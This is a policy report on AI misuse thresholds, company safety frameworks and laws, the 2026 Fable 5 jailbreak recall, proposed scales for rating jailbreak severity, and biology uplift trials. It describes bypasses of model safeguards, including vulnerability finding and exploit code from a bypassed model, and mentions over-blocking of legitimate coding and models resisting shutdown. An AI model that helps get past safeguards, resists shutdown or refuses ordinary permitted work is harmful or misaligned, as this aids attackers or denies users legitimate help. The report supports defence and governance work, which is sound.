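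OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model in the lowest tier might gather public information within a field, or give general information that only an expert could use. A model in the second tier gives help comparable to talking with a specialist, which a layperson would struggle to find online and which lets them troubleshoot successfully. But the lowest tier also includes step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and fixes for common failures, so an evaluator can't assign a tier just by checking whether an answer contains instructions.

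For the second tier, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has "unlimited access" to the tools of 2021. This comparison is demanding because the novice without the model can search for as long as they like, so a model that only saves time on finding facts shouldn't count as providing uplift. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model were more likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol than non-experts with only the internet. That result would be hard to explain if access to facts were the only obstacle.

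### How open-weight models move the baseline

If a company withdraws a hosted model or fixes a bypass, attackers lose an option and the post-AI baseline can fall. The capabilities an open-weight release gives people stay in the baseline permanently.

As long as open-weight models stay only months behind the best hosted ones, safeguards on a hosted model mostly delay harm. Suppose that bypassing a new model would let attackers carry out 200 additional intrusions a month, and that an equally capable open-weight model appears six months later. A safeguard that holds for those six months prevents 1,200 intrusions and gives companies time to repair the flaws attackers would have used. From the seventh month, bypassing the hosted model adds almost no intrusions, even though the technique and the model's answers are the same, because attackers can do the same damage with the open-weight model.

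Not every attacker can use the largest open-weight models, which need expensive computers. A state or an organised gang can buy or rent these, but a petty fraudster may find it easier to copy a bypass from a forum and paste it into a free chatbot. The baseline should be what a particular attacker would really have done, so a developer who cites an open-weight model as the alternative should show that those attackers could and would switch to it.

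The baseline also depends on the task. A downloadable model may write scam emails as well as the best hosted model but be much worse at diagnosing a failed experiment. Bypassing the hosted model's safeguards would then add little for someone writing scam emails, but it may add a great deal for someone diagnosing an experiment.

### Company thresholds

Leading developers set out their capability thresholds in published safety frameworks. Anterola and colleagues cite a comparison by METR, an independent evaluator, that found such thresholds in nine of twelve frameworks. Companies wrote these frameworks voluntarily, but they served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

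OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable".

An outcome is net new if it could not be achieved with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". This pre-AI baseline covers volume uplift as well as capability uplift, because an old kind of attack can count as new if AI makes it possible on a much larger scale or for far less money. However, most high-volume harm fails the other criteria. For example, fraud that builds up over a year, with losses that banks can partly refund, is neither instantaneous nor beyond remedy, and it would have to be enormous to count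 as severe.

Cyberattacks are the main exception. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold if, among other things, it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and OpenAI describes the danger as a rise in the volume of existing attacks. For biological and chemical weapons, the High threshold covers models that enable novices to make known threats. OpenAI expects these attacks to become more frequent as well as more likely, which is consistent with the fact that a gain in skill can add attackers. The next level, "Critical", covers models that could cause severe harm in an unprecedented way.

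OpenAI also used to track persuasion, but removed it in April 2025 because the risks did not fit the five criteria. It now deals with persuasion through its usage policies and by investigating influence operations. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the revised framework as a whole, with some praising its clearer risk categories. Removing persuasion followed from the definition of severe harm, because propaganda usually works slowly, on many people at once, and it would be very difficult to trace thousands of deaths to it. Its harm could still be large, even if it is too gradual to meet that definition.

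Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, took the opposite course in September 2025 by adding a category called harmful manipulation. It covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The category remains in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), where the concern is large-scale harm.

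DeepMind's approach to cyberattacks is close to the expected-harm formula. In version 3.0, a model reached the threshold if it gave enough uplift with high-impact attacks to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". In principle, either more attempts or better ones could produce that harm, although the limit to high-impact attacks excludes petty crime. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing DeepMind's, because OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do, while DeepMind's depends on the harm that would follow. They also note that DeepMind specified a comparison with a world "without generative AI", whereas OpenAI's cyber thresholds contain no comparison of their own.

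Once a model has crossed a misuse threshold, Google DeepMind uses a different baseline to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It considers what other publicly available models can do and how well their developers protect them. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it considers the marginal risk of releasing its own model "likely low". A model can therefore count as dangerous compared with a world without AI and still be acceptable to release because similar models are already available. Each such decision may be reasonable, but over a series of them, ten small increases can compound into a sixfold one.

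OpenAI has a similar provision. If a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if it rigorously confirms the release and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions give limited protection, because a second source may well add little to the overall risk once a dangerous capability is freely available, and safeguards stronger than a careless competitor's can still be weak. The public announcement may be the most useful condition, since it gives outsiders a chance to object.

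Version 3.1 of DeepMind's framework also introduced "tracked capability levels", which cover risks that are significant but not severe. These levels could have covered more of the harm that comes from volume. But so far DeepMind has set them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for risks from AI research and misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions), not for cyberattacks or manipulation.

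Anthropic describes its policy, in an announcement of version 3.0 (2026), as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI, the original policy paired levels of capability with required safeguards and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place. Anthropic never set a firm threshold for cyberattacks. In version 2.2, it wrote that they might pose serious risks but that it was not yet clear where the threshold should be. According to Anterola and colleagues, version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026, so Anthropic tests for cyber capabilities without a commitment that the results will trigger safeguards. Anthropic still puts cyber safeguards on its models, including Fable 5, but the lack of a threshold makes it harder for outsiders to tell when the company has broken a promise.

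Anthropic has given more attention to the problem of many developers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, contains recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments relating to competitors. Anthropic calls safety a collective action problem, in which the total risk depends on several developers. That is the right way to think about accumulation, but a company's policy can bind only that company.

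OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds in September, when it designated Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks.

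The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also published voluntary guidance on misuse. According to CSIS, the updated version takes a marginal-risk approach, which measures what a model adds beyond the tools an attacker already has. Those tools now include other AI models, so a company that followed the guidance literally would use a post-AI baseline. CSIS wants evaluators to report changes in speed, scale, reliability, concealment and required expertise, which cover both volume and capability uplift.

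### What the laws count

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1bn of property damage or loss. Anterola and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures. These thresholds are far lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which starts at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI therefore keeps a separate governance framework for its legal duties.

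Under SB 53, the incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. The cyberattack provision therefore seems not to cover an intrusion in which a criminal closely directs a bypassed model, even if the damage exceeds $1bn.

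SB 53 addresses the public-information argument by excluding risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, so a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives it too. For information, California has therefore chosen something close to a pre-AI baseline. The words "substantially similar form" also seem to allow for the difference between facts and troubleshooting, since no public source contains a diagnosis of one person's failed experiment. One possible gap is that people can post a bypassed model's answers on a website, and a developer might then argue that the website is a source other than a model.

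The EU gives more weight to volume. Its AI Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach and by harm that can spread at scale, and sets no minimum number of deaths. Companies can show that they comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models by following a voluntary code of practice, which covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its tracked categories, but the inclusion of harmful manipulation brought it back into the company's legal duties in Europe.

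OpenAI describes its work on manipulation as exploratory and has set no tiers for it. It argues that monitoring after release is often a better response to influence operations than testing before release. That is reasonable where the danger is volume, because a test can measure how persuasive a message is but not how many accounts will post it. Under this approach, no pre-release test result would oblige OpenAI to hold a model back over manipulation.

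### Harm that is too small and too frequent to count

In 2024 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 859,532 complaints with reported losses of $16.6bn, according to figures cited by Anterola and colleagues. That total is more than 16 times the $1bn threshold in SB 53, but the average complaint was for about $19,300, so reaching the threshold would take nearly 52,000 complaints of that size. If bypassed models increased these losses by 20%, victims would lose another $3.3bn a year, yet no single incident might qualify as catastrophic under the law.

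Reported losses are only a small part of the harm. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500bn a year for cybercrime worldwide, with a plausible range of $100bn to $1tn. The estimate includes spending on defence, so it isn't directly comparable with property damage under SB 53. A 1% increase would add $5bn a year. A company that calculated expected annual harm would notice an increase of that size, but one that looked only for billion-dollar incidents could miss it.

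The definition of a single incident matters a great deal, just as the definition of one attempt affects the split between volume and success. Most people would call it one incident if a self-spreading program damaged 50,000 companies in a weekend. Hardly anyone would say the same if 50,000 criminals used the same posted bypass to defraud one victim each, although the losses might be equal and fixing the bypass might have prevented all of them.

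Other laws cover these smaller harms. Fraud, extortion and unauthorised access to computers are crimes whether or not the criminal used AI. In 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that calls with AI-generated voices are subject to existing limits on robocalls, which generally require the recipient's consent. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Laws against child sexual abuse material are much older, and Kapoor and colleagues count them among the existing defences that an assessment of marginal risk should include.

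These laws mostly apply to the person who commits the crime or the platform that spreads the material. They can deter attackers and limit the damage from each successful attack, but they don't generally require a model's developer to fix a bypass. Enforcement also becomes harder as volume rises, because police investigate offenders one at a time while a model can help thousands at once. OpenAI notes that its safety measures address many harms below its definition of severe. But the Preparedness Framework doesn't require the company to delay a model because of those harms, so the company largely decides how much to spend on preventing them.

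## How the Fable 5 dispute led to a severity scale for bypasses

Neither the companies' thresholds nor the laws gave US officials a way to judge how much a single bypass mattered. In June 2026, officials learned of a bypass of Fable 5 and responded with export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all users for nearly three weeks. The dispute over that decision led Anthropic and several other companies to draft a scale for rating bypasses.

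### The recall

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to trusted partners on June 9. A source close to the company, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said Anthropic had notified the government several times beforehand and officials had not objected.

Two days later, on a Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials. Its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker can use to break into a system. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

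On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington security think tank, notes that no government had restricted an AI model this way before.

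The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which in Anthropic's tests blocked the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. That figure covers only one technique, so it gives little idea of how well the classifier would block others. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

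### What the evidence showed

Anthropic, which had a strong commercial interest in the outcome of the dispute, maintained that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, many less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one of them.

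Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and set up the first programmes at Microsoft and the Pentagon that paid outsiders for reporting flaws, came to a similar view. Anthropic chose her to review the Amazon report, so she was not neutral, but she appears to have been the only outside expert to read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. They needed several manual steps to turn the model's answers into test scripts. She considers this ordinary defensive work and argues that Anthropic could not block it without making the model worse at defence.

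In July Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". The increase in false alarms suggests she was at least partly right about the harm to defenders. In October, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its generally available models still blocked most cyber work and that it was still trying to reduce false alarms for secure coding.

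Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Anthropic's strongest models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Moussouris notes that her colleagues had not read the Amazon report when they signed. Their letter is therefore useful evidence of what other models could do, but not of what Amazon had found.

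The government has published much less about its reasoning, and most of what is known comes from unnamed officials. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. Kahn explains that Mythos, unlike other models, could find several vulnerabilities by itself and chain them into a complete attack. Because Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos with stronger safeguards, officials saw a bypass as a possible route to those abilities. According to CyberScoop, they reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

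Officials also objected to Anthropic's conduct. Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass before the government acted. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* quotes Sacks as saying the company "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly argued in three phone calls that the finding was not a jailbreak that would let people use the model without its safeguards.

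The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic compared the answers in the Amazon report with those of weaker models, whereas officials were worried about what the same technique, or an improved one, might make Fable 5 produce next. Anthropic's comparison could not address that worry, because Anthropic itself described the flaws it had seen in a demonstration as minor and relatively simple, and a test that every competent model passes can't show what the strongest model would do with harder material.

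Other evidence on this point is mixed. Anthropic stated on June 12 that outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal bypass. But CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's own documentation for the model, the UK's AISI had developed a bypass for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. Both statements can be true if AISI's bypass worked for only some kinds of cyber tasks.

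The bypass in the Amazon report looks minor on the published evidence. It is less clear whether officials should have known that on June 12. Anthropic told them that other models could do the same, but it was the company under scrutiny, and it didn't publish its wider comparison until June 30. No neutral party had tested the claim, and there was no agreed standard for what such a test should measure.

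### How the scale works

The Miami Herald, citing Politico, reported that the White House and Anthropic began drafting a shared risk framework on June 18. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors score a bypass on four axes and add up the scores.

Scoring starts with capability gain, which is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have, such as vulnerability scanners, public collections of exploits and other available models. The top score of 4 is for output that is as good as an expert's, or that makes experts much faster, and that would have severe consequences if misused. The score falls if the technique produces many wrong answers and only an expert could pick out the right ones, because the attacker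 still has to supply the expertise. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass is rated CJS-0, or "informational".

Otherwise, the assessors next score breadth, which is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0 for breadth.

The next axis, ease of weaponisation, measures how little effort and skill with language models a person would need to turn a technique they already have into a working attack. A bypass could therefore score high for capability gain because it helps expert hackers, but low for ease because only someone very good at prompting could make it work.

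The last axis, discoverability, measures how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A technique gets full marks if it is public or so obvious that it might as well be. It gets 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work, or if a trusted person reported it and is keeping it confidential.

The total determines a provisional level: CJS-0 (none), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may then raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it because the bypass has revealed a dangerous new flaw in widely used software, because the developer has no quick way to fix the bypass, or because it could be combined with another unfixed bypass.

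Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability in Log4j, a free component that a vast number of programs use to record their activity. Anthropic imagines a bypassed model that finds the flaw in December 2021, the month it became public, when no other tool can. The capability gain is large, and the bypass gets a serious rating. If a bypassed model does the same today, the gain over existing tools is zero and the rating is CJS-0, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it.

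The example also shows why reviewers need to be able to raise a level. A technique that could find Log4Shell and nothing else would score 0 for breadth, but in December 2021 that one finding would have been enough to break into computers all over the world.

Because the baseline moves, each rating needs a date. If a developer leaves a serious bypass unfixed for a year while other models catch up, its rating may fall to zero even though the developer has done nothing. The new rating is reasonable for deciding what to fix next, since fixing the bypass would by then achieve little, but judging whether the developer acted responsibly requires the original rating.

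### The axes and expected harm

Each axis corresponds roughly to one or two factors of expected harm.

| Axis | What earns a high score | Main factor affected |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Output well beyond existing tools | Chance of success and damage per success |
| Breadth | One technique works on many tasks and targets | Chance of completing a long attack; number of attempts |
| Ease of weaponisation | Little skill or effort needed to use the technique | Number of attackers and attempts by each |
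| Discoverability | Technique is public or obvious | Number of attackers |

Three of the four axes thus relate to volume. This makes sense for a bypass that increases capability, since it will do more harm if thousands of people can use it.

If the levels are exponential, as Anthropic intends, adding the scores is the right operation, because expected harm is a product of the factors they measure. For example, if each point stood for a tenfold increase in one factor, a bypass with two points on one axis and one on another would multiply harm by 1,000. Because the real points have no such fixed meaning, nobody can convert a total into dollars or deaths, but it can help a developer decide which of two bypasses to fix first.

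The axes also overlap. A technique that consists of one short, obvious request is easy to find and easy to use, so it scores high on both of the last two axes, and the total may count some of the same attackers twice. Damage has no axis of its own and affects the rating only through the description of the top capability score and the reviewers' power to raise the level. A technique that finds flaws equally well in photo-sharing apps and in water companies' control systems gets one capability score, although a successful attack on the control systems would usually be far worse.

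The rule against lowering a level partly counters companies' incentive to underestimate risk, because a developer can't calculate a high rating and then argue for a lower one. But the developer can still choose low scores at the start. Scoring the capability gain as 0 is unusually useful to the developer because it ends the scoring and sets the level at CJS-0, even for a broad, easy and public bypass that might get a high level with a gain of 1.

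The Fable 5 dispute was about that score. On Anthropic's evidence, the gain from the Amazon technique was zero or close to it. An official who thought the technique could unlock Mythos-level abilities would have given it a much higher score. The draft doesn't make clear whether assessors should score the answers a reporter got or the most dangerous answers the technique could produce. Until it does, two honest assessors could disagree about the next bypass in much the same way.

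### Bypasses that add only volume

Suppose attackers use public tools to break into servers whose owners haven't fixed an old, well-known flaw. They make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000, for an expected harm of $1m. If a bypassed model runs the same tools for them, they make 20,000 attempts a year at the same success rate, and expected harm rises to $20m. The model gives the attackers no new abilities, so an assessor could well score the capability gain as zero and rate the bypass as informational.

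The zero in this case means that the chance of success and the damage haven't changed. The bypass could still add harm, and ruling that out is safe only if the attackers could have made just as many attempts without it, at the same cost and speed.

That will often be true in cybersecurity, because criminals already have scanners that can check huge numbers of computers automatically and free models that write simple code. Without the stopping rule, a bypass that revealed only textbook material could still get full marks for being broad, easy and public, and might outrank a secret technique for finding new flaws. A developer's response team would waste time on the textbook bypass, and the fix could hurt defenders by blocking legitimate work, as happened after the Amazon report.

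Even so, within cybersecurity the rule can miss increases in the scale and speed of attacks. Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) calls such an increase "throughput uplift" and lists it as a risk in its own right. OpenAI's High threshold for cyber capability also covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling. Anthropic's draft partly allows for speed, since a bypass that makes experts much faster can get the top score for capability gain. The bypass in the example might get a high rating if assessors applied that wording to its attackers, although the wording refers to experts and running public tools against old flaws takes little expertise. A better rule would stop the scoring only when the bypass makes an attack neither more likely to succeed nor substantially cheaper or faster than existing tools do.

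Fraud shows why the present rule would not work in a general scale. Anthropic puts scams outside the scope of its cyber classifiers unless they involve malware or have some other cyber context. A deceptive email is therefore in scope if it carries malware, but not if it is nearly identical and asks for a bank transfer instead. This is a sensible way to divide work between classifiers, and Anthropic blocks some of the excluded activities in other ways. But if a developer used the CJS method to rank every kind of bypass, one that let fraudsters send fifty times as many equally convincing messages would be rated informational, the same as one that repeated an encyclopaedia article.

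The draft's emphasis on experts would also cause problems in biology. In computer security, a bypass that helps only novices may give them little they couldn't download. But in biology, raising a novice to the level of a competent graduate is one of the main dangers that company thresholds are meant to catch. An assessor who applied the cyber rubric to biology might give that kind of help a low score.

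### Rival proposals and later revisions

On June 26, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, CNAS published a different scheme, also with four axes. Universality is the range of requests a bypass works on, including across fields such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Depth is whether the bypass works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task the model carries out as an agent. "Unlocks" is how dangerous the resulting content or behaviour is, and diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

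The depth axis has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's draft. It seems a useful addition because a bypass that lasts through a long agent task could help with every step of an intrusion. CNAS does not add its scores together and has no rule that ends the assessment at zero. A capability that is already available ranks low under "unlocks", but officials would still consider how widely the technique had spread. Volume uplift can therefore count for more, but the result is less predictable.

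CNAS also proposes that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency, rather than the developer, assess bypasses through a permanent process. Officials would reproduce each reported bypass, try variants of it, and test it on models from several companies before judging its severity. In June, testing other models would have checked Anthropic's claim about weaker models, and trying variants would have addressed the government's fear of what might come next. The response would depend on the severity, ranging from a simple fix to identity checks or withdrawal of the model. The government could also help likely victims strengthen their defences.

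The obvious model for any such scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for about two decades to rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in CVSS and two later systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates the chance that somebody will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. SSVC replaces the single score with a series of questions that lead to a decision, such as whether to fix a flaw immediately or in the next routine update. Security teams wanted the later systems because they couldn't determine from severity alone which of thousands of flaws attackers would use or what to do first.

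Ratings of a bypass's ease and discoverability are guesses about how many people will use it. Developers of hosted models could replace some of this guesswork with records of how many accounts have tried it. In June, Anthropic promised to begin deploying fixes immediately for the most severe class of bypass, such as one that attackers were using to cripple power grids or banks. A full set of responses would also have to cover the lower levels, where most bypasses will probably fall.

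In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the system grades bypasses by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The first two criteria closely resemble the first two axes of Anthropic's draft, so judging a bypass by what it adds to an attacker's abilities has gained wider support in the industry.

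The government has been working on a separate measure. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that federal agencies had until August 1 to set up a classified process for assessing what frontier models can do. Officials could use such tests to estimate how much harm a complete failure of a model's safeguards might allow, which is what they most feared in June. The tests would not show how close a particular bypass comes to that failure, and outsiders can't check classified results.

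### Who should know about a bypass

A severity scale is of little use if the people who find bypasses can't report them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that developers often provide no clear route to the right team, so its contributors had to rely on personal contacts, which most researchers don't have. After the export controls, Anthropic opened an unpaid programme on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber bypasses of Fable 5. Its programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear bypasses is much more restricted. AI Frontiers attributes the difference to outside pressure on the company over cyber rather than to the severity of the risks.

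A better argument for treating the fields differently is that some bypasses are far more dangerous to publish than others. If a bypass would help somebody build a biological weapon, one hostile reader may be enough to cause a disaster, which isn't true of a bypass that yields routine security advice. This justifies keeping the details secret, but not making the bypass hard to report privately.

Public disclosure also achieves less for a hosted model than for ordinary software. When researchers publish a software flaw, thousands of organisations can install a repair or switch off the affected program. Only the developer can fix a bypass of a hosted model, and the developer can learn about it privately. Publication mainly helps by putting pressure on a slow developer and letting others check its claims. Researchers can achieve much of this by publishing the severity of a bypass and the evidence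 for it, while withholding the technique until the developer has had time to respond.

The discoverability axis scores a confidential technique 0, so a developer can lower a bypass's rating by persuading the person who found it to keep quiet, even if a hostile team could find it independently. A researcher who thinks a developer is ignoring a serious problem could raise the rating by publishing the technique, which would also make the problem worse. Assessors could remove both incentives by scoring how hard the technique would be to rediscover and separately recording who already knows it.

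If several independent reviewers had received Amazon's findings in June, the public would not have had to choose between trusting a company that was defending its product and trusting officials who gave few reasons. Anthropic chose Moussouris, the only outside reviewer who spoke publicly. Kahn reports that an unnamed source told Axios this choice may have made the dispute worse, because the administration regarded Moussouris as a political opponent.

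## Measuring capability uplift in biology

In the Fable 5 dispute, both sides judged what a bypass added by looking at the model's answers. Researchers in biology have a more direct method, called an uplift trial, which tests whether people with a model do better at a task than people without one. The largest trial so far found little benefit for novices in a real laboratory, although a study of computer-based tasks found a large benefit.

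### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about and split them at random into two groups. One group can use the internet, and the other can also use one or more AI models. Everyone gets the same task and the same amount of time.

People who choose to use AI in a laboratory probably differ from people who don't. They may be more motivated or know more biology. Randomly assigning who gets the model tends to even out such differences, especially in large groups, so a big gap in results is then probably due to the model.

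The internet-only group supplies a pre-AI baseline, but only if researchers block the AI-written answers in search results as well as chatbots.

Scoring should be blind to which group produced the work, because a scorer who expects AI to help might give its users the benefit of the doubt. Participants know whether they have a chatbot, and their expectations may affect how hard they try. Researchers should also register their main outcome in advance so that they can't later pick the most striking comparison.

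Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so trials use harmless tasks that need similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that results on these tasks may not carry over to the real one. They suggest describing tasks along several dimensions and checking that performance on one predicts performance on others like it. That would help, but researchers would still have to judge whether results on the most similar harmless task apply to the dangerous one.

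Researchers estimate what a complete bypass would give an attacker by testing a model with its safeguards switched off. Some developers keep a "helpful-only" version for this, with the safeguards against harmful answers removed. If the safeguards stayed on, a poor result could mean either that the model had little to offer or that participants couldn't get past its refusals, and a new bypass could suddenly remove the second obstacle. A real bypass may unlock less than a helpful-only model does, but the result still isn't a true upper limit, because a determined attacker may get more out of the model than a volunteer with a few weeks to spare.

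The first trials tested planning on paper. In 2024, researchers at the think tank RAND found no significant difference (*p* = 0.64) between teams that had both a model and the web and teams that had only the web, according to a table of past studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). The same year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Both groups' answers were slightly more accurate with the model, but the gains were not statistically significant. Both studies tested models that are now far out of date. The first laboratory trials were tiny, with eight participants in one and ten in another.

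### The Active Site trial

In summer 2025 the non-profit Active Site ran a much larger laboratory trial, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had almost no laboratory experience, though half were from biological fields. Over eight weeks they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

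Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The organisers gave participants goals but no instructions, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked.

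The trial randomly assigned 76 people to the internet-only group and 77 to the group with models. The second group could use every leading model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including two that came out during the trial. The models ran without safety classifiers, which is close to a complete bypass but perhaps not the same, because a model can keep its refusal training when its classifiers are off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment. Two couriers collected samples under code names and mixed the groups' work together, so the scorers couldn't tell who had used a model.

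| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio (95% interval, where reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (the primary outcome) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | n/a | n/a | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

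Five people in the internet group and four in the model group finished the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.759). Growing cells was the only task the models seemed to help people finish. That gain was just short of significance among all participants (*p* = 0.059) and significant among those who attended nearly every session (*p* = 0.025), but the latter result is weaker evidence because it excludes people who dropped out.

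Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with an 85.5% probability that there was some improvement. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the primary outcome.

The clearest benefit was that the model group got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The estimated probability that models helped people advance was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. On average, the model group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

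That speed is hard to classify. In a trial with a deadline, someone who works faster is more likely to finish, so a gain in speed can look like a gain in ability. An attacker with no deadline might reach the same result without the model a few weeks later. But many novices give up during the early steps, so a model that gets them started may give some chance of success to people who would otherwise have achieved nothing.

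The participants' accounts fit the modest result. Those with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show careful handling. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. In the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. People using them placed their first orders sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to order the right things.

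Inexperience with AI may explain some of this. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failing experiment can be easier to diagnose than a novice's description of it. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not have changed much.

### What a null result can rule out

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Active Site planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would complete the core tasks. The actual rates were much lower, and Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial therefore had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

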